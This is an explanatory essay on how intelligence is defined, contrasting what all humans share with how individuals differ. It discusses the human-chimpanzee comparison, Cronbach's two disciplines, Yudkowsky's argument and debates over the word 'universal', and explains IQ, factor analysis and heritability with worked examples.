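# Defining Intelligence: What All Humans Share, How Humans Differ, and the Comparison with Chimpanzees

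## Two questions about intelligence

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, but the psychologists, biologists and computer scientists who study it have never agreed on a definition. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions before proposing their own in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Researchers disagree partly because the word is used to answer two different questions: why one person solves more problems than another, and why humans in general can do so many things that no other animal can, such as tell a story, write down a proof or build an aircraft.

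For the question about humans in general, the obvious comparison is with chimpanzees, which together with bonobos are our closest living relatives. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived roughly six to seven million years ago, and a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one. Pothos and Widdows (2025) write in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that chimpanzees can recognise abstract symbols, solve unfamiliar problems, and make tools for catching ants and termites, sometimes finishing a tool before they first use it. But they find no evidence that any animal besides humans does science. They think the outcomes differ far more than the underlying abilities do, with complex language as the obvious exception, and they do not conclude that humans have a special mental ingredient.

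Language also shows how different the two questions can be. Nearly every child learns to talk, and on much the same timetable. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* quotes a summary by Karin Stromswold, who studies how children acquire language. Most children say their first words between 9 and 15 months, and English-speaking children start joining words in pairs at around 18 to 24 months. By some point between the ages of three and four, the vast majority of what they say is completely grammatical, a stage no chimpanzee reaches even with teaching.

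Adults nevertheless differ a good deal in what they can do with their own language. In an experiment that *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* recounts, Ewa Dąbrowska asked Polish adults to put invented nouns into the dative, a case whose endings follow predictable rules. Scores ranged from 29 to 100 percent correct, and people with larger vocabularies did better (the correlation was 0.65). *Language Analytic Ability, Print Exposure, Memory and Comprehension of Complex Syntax* (Winckel and Dąbrowska, 2024) looks for the reasons behind such differences. In that study, 79 native English speakers in Britain took a hard test of complicated sentences. Each sentence stayed on the screen and there was no time limit, so that a poor memory or a slow pace would affect scores as little as possible. How much people read and how well they could work out what job a word does in a sentence both mattered a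 lot, and much more than the ability to pick up sequences without trying.

For this one skill, then, there is a decent answer to why some people do better than others. That answer does not explain why humans do better than chimpanzees, because a lack of books is not what keeps a chimpanzee from mastering subordinate clauses. Similarly, a complete account of what lets human children learn a language would apply equally to the Polish speaker who scored 29 percent and the one who scored 100, so it would not by itself explain the difference between them.

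A *species-typical capacity* is one that nearly every normally developing member of the species has, such as the ability to learn a first language. *Individual differences* are variations between people, such as how well they handle hard sentences. Researchers have to find out where the shared capacity ends and individual differences begin, and they can get it wrong. Winckel and Dąbrowska present their work as a challenge to an older consensus in linguistics that all native speakers end up with more or less the same grammar.

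In everyday speech, people tend to use the word "intelligent" for differences between individuals. Nobody calls a particular pigeon intelligent for finding its way home over 100 kilometres, as Pothos and Widdows remark, or a particular child intelligent for learning to walk. Pothos and Widdows call such skills "default competencies". The intelligence quotient (IQ), the most familiar number in the field, also measures differences. It began as an actual quotient. Testers divided a child's "mental age" on a test by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old got 120. They gave up the division long ago and now compare a person's result with those of other people the same age, on a scale where the mean is 100 and the standard deviation usually 15. On that scale, a person who scores 115 did better than about 84 percent of their age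 group. If everyone in the group became twice as good at the test, the average would return to 100 as soon as the testers updated their norms.

Legg and Hutter stress that IQ is always performance relative to some larger group of people. That group includes no chimpanzees. The same is true of the g factor, the common element that statisticians extract from many different mental tests. Pothos and Widdows credit the tests with predicting success at school and at work, and even how long people live, but they find that the testing literature has rather little to offer on what sets human intelligence apart from other kinds.

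### Cronbach's two disciplines

The psychology profession split along a similar line. In his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Cronbach (1957) described two groups of researchers who trained separately and took little notice of each other's journals. Experimental psychologists change conditions and observe the effects, while correlational psychologists look for patterns in variation that already exists.

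Experimenters and testers each treat what the other group studies as noise. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether people remember more after a rest. Some people remember more than others with or without a rest, so the experimenter averages over these differences or picks subjects who are as alike as possible. A tester studies those differences. Cronbach wrote that the correlational psychologist is "in love with just those variables the experimenter left home ...".

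Cronbach wanted the two groups to merge, and one of his examples shows what each could miss alone. Wolfgang Böhm showed some people a sound film, while matched groups read the text of the soundtrack. Average comprehension was almost the same either way. But scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with how well people understood the film and only 0.30 with how well they understood the text. Someone who looked only at the averages would have concluded that the medium made no difference.

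Cronbach's address divided psychology by method, and it put variation between species on the correlational side, together with variation between persons. This makes sense, since no experimenter can turn a human into a chimpanzee to see what changes. Why humans outdo other animals is therefore not simply a question for experimenters. Cronbach thought American psychologists had more or less dropped the comparison of species by then, and that their "comparative psychology" had shrunk to experiments on the white rat. Later writers often reduce the address to a contrast between what people share and how they differ. In 2022, *Can we measure individual differences in cognitive measures reliably via smartphones?* described the experimental tradition as the search for processes that are universal across individuals, and the correlational tradition as the study of differences such as IQ. That summary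 is partly fair, since Cronbach does say that the early testers were in effect estimating the standard deviation while general psychologists were estimating the average.

There is a statistical reason why the two kinds of research pull apart, and Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, spelled it out. In the Stroop task people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears, and the word is itself the name of a colour. Blue ink is harder to name when the word is "red". For an experimenter this is a wonderfully reliable effect: Many Labs 3, a project that reran well-known experiments in a number of laboratories, found it in every attempt. For a tester "reliable" means something else, namely that the task puts people in the same order when they take it twice. The usual statistic for that is

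reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

For example, if the variance between people is 80 and the other two terms add up to 20, reliability is 80/100, or 0.8. If the variance between people falls to 5 and the measurement stays as precise as before, reliability drops to 5/25, or 0.2. If everyone showed the effect to the same degree, reliability would be zero. With measurement error held constant, the more alike people are on a task, the worse the task is at ranking them. *Reliability and statistical power* noted in July 2026 that the Stroop effect often has low reliability in the tester's sense.

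Better task design can make measures of individual differences more reliable. In 2023, *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reported new versions of these tasks that gave reliable estimates of individual differences in under 100 trials each. But no redesign can reveal differences that don't exist, so a mental capacity that everyone had to the same degree would not show up in a table of correlations, however much people depended on it.

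### Three meanings of "universal"

The word "universal" comes up constantly in arguments about intelligence, and people use it for at least three different things.

A capacity can be universal in the sense that nearly all humans share it, as with walking and learning to talk. Being universal in this sense implies nothing about how humans compare with other possible minds.

A *definition* can be universal because it applies to any mind, whether human, animal or machine. Legg and Hutter wanted such a definition, and they state it informally as "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal measure adds up the reward an agent can expect in every environment a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on simpler environments. Nobody can apply it directly to a real agent, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence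 Measure* notes, but in theory it gives every agent a score, from the simplest reflex machine to a perfect learner.

Finally, a *mind* can be universal in the sense that it could in principle come to understand anything. The physicist David Deutsch thinks human minds are like this. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues from the theory of computation that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other. So a human brain can think whatever any other thinker can, given enough time and memory, and technology can supply more of both.

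That is a far bolder claim than saying that humans have a lot in common, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged it in the interview *David Deutsch*. Patel said that 21 to 24 percent of Americans came out at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people cannot total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, they are held back by software rather than hardware, meaning what they have learned so far and what they want badly enough to learn. Patel then brought up identical twins who grew up in different families and whose IQ scores still correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured feature of how adults treat children might explain it, which is a weak reply, since he could not name the feature. But the twins only bear on his view of why people differ. His claim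 about what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is compatible with almost any spread of test scores.

In the same interview, Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could also run a human mind if someone were able to rewire it neuron by neuron. If so, both species have universal hardware, and the difference between humans and chimpanzees must lie in the program. Deutsch suggests that this difference is creativity, the ability to guess at explanations. It let our ancestors copy complicated new behaviour by working out what the other person was trying to do, which Deutsch thinks no other living ape can manage. Whether or not this is right, it does not follow from the theory of computation.

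Experts mix these meanings up in public. In late 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that humans only look general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis used "general" in a sense close to Deutsch's. He argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised all-purpose computer, and that such a system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and three co-authors answered a few months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They define universal intelligence as the ability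 to act intelligently in all computable environments, distinguish it from what Hassabis calls general intelligence, and deny that humans have either. They argue that people, with finite memory, time and attention, handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether idealised or real resources should count. The word "universal" has also changed meaning. Legg and Hutter used it for a measure on which even a fly gets a score, but here it describes an ability that would score near the top. Neither side has argued against the modest meaning, "shared by all humans". People could be as specialised as LeCun thinks and still all share the same specialities, which is all that a comparison with chimpanzees requires.

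### Why the choice matters

"Intelligence" may name two concepts, although a single meaning for every purpose would be tidier. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that the word should mean the same when someone compares a woman with a man as when someone compares two AI systems, because otherwise two concepts share one name. Chen takes the method for defining terms from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who developed it for "probability". Carnap found that "probability" referred to two concepts, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, with no broader concept that covered both, so he gave them separate labels.

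The choice matters when the subject is not a person, especially when people try to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn and act across about as many domains as humans. Chen points out that a rise from 50 to 55 on an IQ test might be a big step for an AI system but hardly show on a scale designed for humans. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference more clearly with chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until its engineers reworked it. Kasparov stood out among people for how well he played chess, but Deep Blue was at least his equal at that. His advantage over Deep Blue was that he could cope with new rules, which any decent club player can also do.

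## The argument for starting from what all humans share

The ability to cope when the rules change, which Kasparov shared with any decent club player and Deep Blue lacked, is close to what Eliezer Yudkowsky means by intelligence. Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), best known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Since at least 2002 he has argued that anyone who wants to understand minds, or build one, should start from what nearly all humans can do and other animals cannot. He has made the argument in pieces, across papers, blog posts and interviews. Put together, it has four steps:

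1. People only ever deal with human minds, so the differences between humans fill their attention. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, writes that people compete on these differences and recognise each other by them, and so easily pay them too much attention.
2. These differences are small compared with what separates any human from other animals. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), Yudkowsky describes the g factor as an abstraction from "millimeter height differences among a species of giants".
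3. What needs explaining is the breadth of human achievement. In a 2018 podcast, which MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*, Yudkowsky sums up the mystery by saying that humans can build space shuttles and go to the Moon, and mice can't.
4. So a definition meant to guide the study or building of minds should point at the difference between species. The proper target for AI researchers, according to Yudkowsky's 2002 paper, is the "vast store of complexity that separates a human from an amoeba".

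Step 1 is easy to believe. Yudkowsky notes in his 2006 chapter that no anthropologist returns from a newly discovered tribe and excitedly reports that its members eat food and tell each other stories. But he cites no experiment for this step, and people might also notice the differences between humans because those differences are large. Step 1 explains how people could overrate the differences, which matters only if step 2 is true.

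Yudkowsky cares about the definition because he thinks the everyday one leads people to underestimate AI. Someone who hears "intelligence" and thinks of Einstein may think intelligence is no match for a gun, forgetting that humans used their intelligence to invent guns.

### Where Einstein belongs on the scale

In lectures Yudkowsky often drew step 2 as a line, and his essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) describes two versions of it. The everyday version runs from the "village idiot", an old insult for someone thought stupid, to Einstein. Yudkowsky's own version places the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein towards the left, with the two humans side by side, and continues to the right for minds beyond any human. The line also serves as a forecast of how machines will improve, and Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) discusses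 it that way.

Yudkowsky puts the village idiot and Einstein together because their brains have the same design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, though Einstein's genes may have added some "engine tweaks". He adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart. He contrasts this placement with a third line, which his colleague Carl Shulman thought some academics had in mind. That line spaces the village idiot, the average human and the college professor evenly, and puts Einstein to the right of "transhuman".

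At the 2006 Singularity Summit, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said Yudkowsky's drawing seemed wrong to him. He thought Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky later answered in the essay that the right-hand side belongs to things like a "Jupiter Brain", a mind with a planet-sized brain.

That is a poor answer. Most of the examples come from science fiction, and Yudkowsky admits in the same essay that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy. Even if planet-sized minds are possible, extending the line far past Einstein doesn't show how to divide the part between the chimpanzee and Einstein.

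In the comments at Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay appeared, one reader noted that a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the distance from mouse to Einstein is tiny too. This is a good objection, whether or not the reader meant it as one, because a list of shared parts cannot show that the big gap falls between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky has a stronger argument for step 2, based on how evolution builds complicated organs. Another reader asked what the units were, and whether Einstein was 20 percent smarter than that reader, or three or ten times as smart.

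Anna Salamon, another commenter, pointed out that there are at least two scales. One measures how much design work it takes to produce a mind. On that scale, chimpanzees are obviously much further from humans than humans are from each other, because the genetic differences took so much longer to evolve. The other measures what a mind can accomplish. On that scale the comparison is less obvious, especially if we count absolute differences instead of ratios. For example, the village idiot and the chimpanzee both score zero if we count new theories in physics.

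Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two scales would diverge so much. He replied that anyone can place Einstein far above everyone else by counting how many times each person has invented general relativity. He wanted the line to show the "generator" that produces accomplishments, not the accomplishments themselves. A clone of Einstein who had the same education but was locked in an asylum at 23 would have an equally good mind and no accomplishments.

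He also imagined a virus that kills enough high scorers to shift the whole IQ curve down by one standard deviation. He thought the next generation would still have physicists. In our world these people might have managed a McDonald's, but in that one teachers would have called them bright from an early age and steered them to university. He seems right about how societies hand out jobs, and this is a good reason to think that careers exaggerate the underlying differences in ability, but we can't infer from it how good the new physicists would be.

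The most useful reply in the thread separates two kinds of ability. Einstein and the village idiot both picked up their native language as children without lessons, and both can work out what other people want and roughly how objects move. The commenter thought they might be much further apart in slow, deliberate reasoning than the drawing suggests. If so, Yudkowsky and Hofstadter could each be right about some abilities, and it would be a mistake to draw one line for all of them.

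### Pigeons and fire

Step 4 does not depend on Yudkowsky winning this dispute, as another of his analogies shows. An inventor who wants to build the first flying machine should ask how birds stay in the air at all. Suppose someone instead tests hundreds of pigeons for speed, turning radius and so on, finds that the scores correlate, and extracts a common factor, "Fly-Q", that predicts how well a pigeon will do on the next test. The statistics might be sound, but however much the pigeons varied, Fly-Q would not capture wings, because every pigeon in the sample has them. Similarly, even if Einstein were as far to the right as Hofstadter liked, a measure of what set him apart from other people would leave out what he had in common with them.

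The analogy has a limit, because differences between individuals sometimes reveal how a mechanism works. If a pigeon loses its tail feathers and can no longer steer, the inventor learns what tails are for. Yudkowsky accepts that g is some evidence that general intelligence exists, though he considers the comparison of humans with chimpanzees much stronger evidence.

A sceptic can fairly ask anyone who starts from the difference between species to define that difference. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, answers with a story about early scientists who want to know why fire is hot and are asked what they mean by "fire". It is wiser for them to say that fire is the bright orange hot stuff coming out of that heap of sticks. If they said it was the release of phlogiston, a substance that 18th-century chemists believed escaped from things as they burned, they would build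 a false theory into the question. Similarly, Yudkowsky suggests, intelligence is the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that can play chess, invent guns, and figure out gravity by watching lights in the sky.

He also has a theory, labeled as such, which defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization here means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in one's preferences, as Deep Blue steered a chess game towards a win. "Cross-domain" distinguishes humans from bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams, because a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" distinguishes human engineers from natural selection, which also produces solutions in many domains but is slower and needs far more computation.

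Yudkowsky avoids building a theory of intelligence into the question because a definition chosen too early can settle an argument by accident. In one of his examples, about whether an AI could improve itself, someone defines self-improvement as an increase in Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that would produce the system. They can then prove that an isolated, deterministic system improves only as the logarithm of time, which is extremely slow. But the proof doesn't rule out a program that rewrites its own code and invents powerful technology without "improving" in this sense.

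Arthur Jensen, a leading psychometrician, had already drawn a very different lesson from phlogiston. In *Phlogiston, Animal Magnetism, and Intelligence* (1994), he recalls that believers in phlogiston could point to fire but had no way to measure phlogiston, and that the concept disappeared once chemists understood combustion as rapid oxidation. He thought "intelligence" was in the same position and that psychologists should drop the word.

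For Yudkowsky, intelligence is like fire, which everyone can see, while for Jensen it is like phlogiston, a supposed essence behind what everyone can see. They could both be right, since Jensen agrees that the phenomena would remain if we stopped using the word. But the history of fire also shows that pointing to examples, though a sensible way to begin a definition, doesn't guarantee that the examples belong together. Someone who collected examples of "bright hot stuff" would have included the sun, which does not burn in the chemist's sense, and left out rust, which forms by slow oxidation.

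### Amoebas, chimpanzees and mice

Yudkowsky contrasts humans with different species in different works. In 2002 he used the amoeba. The 2008 essay relies mainly on the chimpanzee, and the 2018 interview starts with chimpanzees before moving on to mice and spiders. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "intelligence" to mean "the property that separates humans from mice", rather than what separates nerds from jocks.

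He moved back and forth between animals rather than replacing one with another over the years. The 2006 chapter uses lizards, chimpanzees, mice and amoebas within a few paragraphs, and another page of the supplement, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, goes back to chimpanzees, noting that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in the last thirty years and chimpanzees none. The animal is mostly there for rhetorical effect, but changing it changes the definition, because the definition leaves out whatever the animal can already do.

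An amoeba is a single cell, so the contrast with humans includes everything a nervous system does, such as sight, movement and memory. That suits the 2002 paper, which is about how to design a mind from scratch and criticizes earlier AI researchers for assuming that a general intelligence could do without senses. But a mouse would also pass most of the test. Step 2 is trivially true when humans are compared with an amoeba, so it tells us very little.

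Defining intelligence as what humans have and mice lack would exclude basic sight and navigation but include abilities that humans share with other apes. The supplement defines intelligence broadly, as "the whole package", which includes the ability to move a crowd to tears and the ability to aim a rifle. Charisma is included because it comes from the brain. Yudkowsky made much the same point in 2006, when he complained that the word "intelligence" made people think of a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire with an IQ of only 120. The billionaire's social skills are also mental abilities, and both people have the abilities that distinguish humans from chimpanzees.

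Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives the narrowest definition of intelligence. Chimpanzees see well, use their hands cleverly and live in complicated groups, so these abilities can't explain why only humans have laboratories. The differences that remain are something like full language, science and the ability to learn almost any trade. An engineer who worked from this list alone would leave out a great deal, because it omits what humans and chimpanzees both get from a primate brain, which a computer lacks. The comparison with chimpanzees is the right one for finding out what makes humans so versatile, but a comparison with amoebas would give a better list of everything a machine would need.

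### One thing or a bundle

Even if we compare humans only with chimpanzees, the gap might consist of one ability or many. Yudkowsky has suggested both. In 2018 he spoke of humans, chimpanzees, mice and spiders as if they differed along a single dimension. In 2002 he called intelligence a "supersystem" of many parts that depend on each other, and said he was biased against the search for a single essence. He compared the parts to organs. A heart does not catch prey directly, but a hunter could not hunt at all without one.

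These views are compatible if many parts add up to one general capability, as the parts of a car engine add up to one amount of horsepower. The main reason to believe in such a capability is that humans outperform chimpanzees at so many unrelated things. Humans did not evolve to land probes on Mars or prove Fermat's Last Theorem, yet they have done both, and it would be an odd coincidence if each achievement depended on a separate ability.

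The most likely common element is learning. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, another page of the 2025 supplement, recommends asking how much something learns rather than how much it knows. In its example, Alice and Beth have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may get to the office faster, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid the rush hour, or help plan another town's streets. The supplement also acknowledges that nobody has a mature formal theory of what makes one mind more general than another.

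Others doubt that a single dimension exists. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects the "linear model", which holds that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, by intelligence. Such a ranking does look hopeless for animals, because zoologists have many measures for many kinds of animal thinking but none that would put a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus in order. The four species Yudkowsky chose are easier to rank, since few people would dispute that humans are more versatile than chimpanzees, but a ranking that works for those four may not work for a fifth species or for a machine.

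It is also unclear whether the Moon landing should be credited to individuals or to groups. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argues that humans with computers, and humans in societies and organisations, come closer to general intelligence than any individual does. The Moon landing took thousands of people, using textbooks that earlier generations had written. In 2018 Yudkowsky said of it that "we think it has something to do with our brains". He is surely right, but much of the explanation could also lie outside the brain. Once the definition says where the ability comes from, it includes a theory and no longer just points to an example. Similarly, someone who defines fire by pointing at burning sticks has not yet said whether the heat comes from the wood or the air, and it turned out to take both.

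### More general than a chimpanzee, but not at human level

General intelligence is the ability to learn to handle many different kinds of problem, while human-level intelligence means performing about as well as people do. People often confuse the two because humans are the only known example of both. Yudkowsky thinks, with good reason, that a mind could have one without the other.

Humans inherited much besides generality, including equipment that evolved for walking, throwing stones and outwitting each other. A mind without that equipment might be weaker than any healthy adult and still be able to learn a far wider range of subjects than a chimpanzee can. It would not resemble a person with a disability, or any creature that has lived so far.

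A general mind could also be far better than humans at some skills. Harris said in the 2018 interview that "human-level" AI had always struck him as a mirage, since the calculator in his phone is already superhuman at arithmetic and any general AI could include one. Yudkowsky agreed that a machine exactly level with humans across a wide range of skills was a "straw target", but he thought one mind could sensibly be called ahead of another overall. Chimpanzees may be better than humans at drawing ants out of a nest with a stick, but little else depends on that skill, and humans do better when they face a complicated problem.

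Generality comes in degrees, too. Deep Blue could play chess but not checkers. The methods behind AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, were more general because they also worked for chess, but they could not have been used to fetch a carton of milk. Humans are much more general than that, but not fully general, since even the cleverest person cannot play chess unaided as well as the best machines. Yudkowsky sees a "very sharp jump in generality" between chimpanzees and humans. The evolution of humans from apes is also part of his case for a fast takeoff, in which machines would pass quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. But a machine that made the same jump in generality could still be worse than people at most jobs, or it could be better at nearly all of them.

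### Room for both meanings

Psychometricians might reply that Yudkowsky can use his concept of intelligence as long as he doesn't try to replace theirs. Jensen went further. In *The g Factor* (1998), four years after the phlogiston essay, he proposed keeping the word "intelligence" for differences between species and no longer using it for differences between people.

Jensen's reason was that psychologists had long failed to agree on what intelligence is. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked fourteen eminent psychologists to define it and got fourteen different answers. Charles Spearman, who discovered g, concluded that the word had become "a mere vocal sound". Two psychologists repeated the exercise with 25 experts in 1986 and still found substantial disagreement. Jensen proposed speaking of particular mental abilities, and of g, when comparing people. By his definition,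 all biologically normal members of a species have the same intelligence, because they share the neural structures and processes that make intelligent behaviour possible.

Jensen agrees with Yudkowsky about this, although he spent his career measuring differences between people. Their concepts differ slightly, however. Jensen's covers perception, attention, learning and memory, and he says that some of these belong to virtually every animal. That is closer to what separates a human from an amoeba than to what separates a human from a chimpanzee. The restriction to "biologically normal" members also matters, because severe brain damage can leave a person with fewer abilities than a healthy ape.

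Step 4 of Yudkowsky's argument is about definitions for people who study or build minds. Other purposes call for other definitions, so the argument doesn't require psychologists to give up their tests. A commenter at Overcoming Bias objected that humans now compete with each other rather than with lions, so it matters a lot to them whether they are smarter than the people around them. Schools also need to compare children with each other, rather than with chimpanzees, to find out which ones need extra help.

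The two meanings of intelligence can coexist, much as Carnap let two concepts of probability coexist under separate labels. The problem comes from using a number that belongs to one meaning for the other, as when someone pictures a superintelligent machine as a person with an IQ of 900. On the usual scale, that is more than 53 standard deviations above the human average. No human population could provide norms for such a score, and nobody could infer from it what the machine could do.

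## What IQ and the g factor measure

An IQ test combines tasks that seem to have little in common, such as explaining words, doing arithmetic, copying patterns with coloured blocks and repeating strings of digits. The main justification for adding up the results goes back to the British psychologist Charles Spearman, who found that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at the rest.

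Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared how children did at school with how finely they could tell apart sounds, shades and weights. His best data came from a preparatory school for boys. He had examination results in four subjects, which he adjusted for age, along with a ranking of musical ability and a test of how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. ("English" here means all lessons taught in English, including history, geography and scripture.) All fifteen correlations were positive:

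| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other. The correlations didn't have to be positive. Boys who practised the violin, for example, might have had less time for Latin, which could have made that correlation negative. But later researchers kept finding positive correlations with other tests and other people. In 1998 Jensen wrote that psychologists had spent a century looking for mental tests that don't correlate with each other, and that he had yet to find a genuine exception.

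Spearman also concluded, more boldly, that the common element in the sensory tests was the same thing as general intelligence. Measurement errors weaken correlations, so he corrected for them by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. At a village school with 24 children, ratings of intelligence correlated 0.38 with the sensory tests. The ratings correlated only 0.55 with each other and the sensory tests only 0.25, so the corrected figure was 0.38/√(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1.02. He averaged this with other estimates and got 1.00, a perfect correlation.

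To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target, and worked out from their hits alone that they had been aiming at the same numbers. So the formula works when errors are random. But people who rate children may share the same prejudices, in which case their errors are not random, and at the village school the formula multiplied the raw correlation by 2.7. Data on 24 children can't support such a strong conclusion.

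Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for. French and English marks correlate at 0.67, so English marks account for about 45 percent of the variance in French (0.67 × 0.67), not 67 percent, as people sometimes assume. If a boy is one standard deviation above average in English, the best guess is that he is 0.67 standard deviations above average in French. Individual boys scatter widely around that guess, and the scatter makes up the other 55 percent of the variance. Spearman squared his own correlations, turning 0.86 into 74 percent.

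### How to extract a common factor

Spearman's explanation was that every task draws on one general factor, which he later called g, plus something specific to the task. As a formula:

score = average + loading × g + remainder

Here g is how far a person stands above or below the group's average on the common factor, in standard deviations. The loading is how strongly the test depends on g, and the remainder is everything else that affects this score, including luck. The model assumes that the remainders are uncorrelated with g and with each other.

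Nobody observes g directly, so psychologists have to work backwards from the correlations. If we put every test on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a test's loading is its correlation with g, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary correlates 0.72 with arithmetic and 0.63 with block puzzles, and arithmetic correlates 0.56 with block puzzles. Then:

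- vocabulary loading × arithmetic loading = 0.72
- vocabulary loading × puzzle loading = 0.63
- arithmetic loading × puzzle loading = 0.56

Multiplying the top two lines and dividing by the bottom one gives the square of the vocabulary loading, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. The vocabulary loading is therefore 0.9, which makes the arithmetic loading 0.8 and the puzzle loading 0.7. The squares of the three loadings, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49, average about 0.65, so g accounts for about 65 percent of the variance in the three tests. The same calculation gives 63 percent for Spearman's six measures. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the figure is typically 40 to 60 percent in modern test batteries.

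Fitting the model to three tests is a weak check on it, because three correlations are usually enough to solve for three loadings whether or not a common factor exists. Four tests give six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can fail to fit. If one factor explains all the correlations, the correlation of Classics with English times that of French with maths should equal the correlation of Classics with maths times that of French with English. In Spearman's data the products are 0.52 and 0.47, close but not equal. In larger collections of tests, the mismatches were often too big to be due to chance.

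### Why an ability that everyone shares disappears

The formula for a correlation uses only deviations from the average:

r = sum of (x − average x)(y − average y) ÷ √[sum of (x − average x)² × sum of (y − average y)²]

If everyone's score on x rises by the same number c, the average also rises by c. Each person's deviation is then (x + c) − (average x + c), which still equals x − average x. Every term in the formula stays the same, so the correlation does too. The loadings don't change either, because psychologists calculate them from the correlations.

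For example, suppose a vocabulary test has an average of 50 points, a standard deviation of 10 and a g loading of 0.9, so that each standard deviation of g adds 9 points. A woman one standard deviation above average on g, whose score is lowered 2 points by the remainder, gets 50 + 9 − 2 = 57. If a capacity for language that all humans share adds 1,000 points to everybody's score, she gets 1,057 and the average rises to 1,050. The shared capacity now makes up most of her score, but the analysis subtracts it at the start as part of the average. A researcher who had only the correlations could not tell how large the bonus was, or whether there was one.

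The same thing happens with single questions. In Jensen's example, 60 percent of adults can jump a two-foot hurdle and 40 percent cannot, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With a two-inch hurdle, nearly everyone would pass and the variance would be close to zero. If everyone passed, no correlation could be calculated, because the formula would require dividing by zero. Test makers have little use for such questions, so they tend to leave out the things that everybody can do. Krakauer notes a similar problem in tests of AI models, which become useless for factor analysis when all the leading models score near the maximum.

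An ability is harder to detect when people differ only a little in it. Spearman gave this as one reason why researchers at Columbia University had found an average correlation of only 0.06 between laboratory tests and students' grades. Universities select able people, so the students were more alike than schoolchildren, and this alone would have lowered the correlations. But he put more of the blame on the testing, because the Columbia team tried to fit 22 tests, along with notes on the shape of each student's nose, into 45 minutes.

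Shared abilities still matter to g. If nobody could learn language, everyone would score zero on vocabulary and there would be no differences to correlate. The results also depend on who takes the test. If half the people in the sample were replaced by chimpanzees, who did not get the 1,000 points, the capacity for language would vary enormously and dominate the results. Factor analysis can therefore detect a difference between species, but only when the data include more than one species.

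### Heritability and the number of fingers

Heritability has the same limitation, because it too is a share of variance:

heritability = variance due to genetic differences ÷ total variance

Genes build human hands with five fingers, yet the heritability of having five fingers is close to zero. Almost everyone has genes for five, and most people with fewer lost one in an accident, so the differences come mostly from the environment. A trait can depend completely on genes and still have very low heritability, so high heritability for IQ does not mean that IQ depends more on genes than the number of fingers does.

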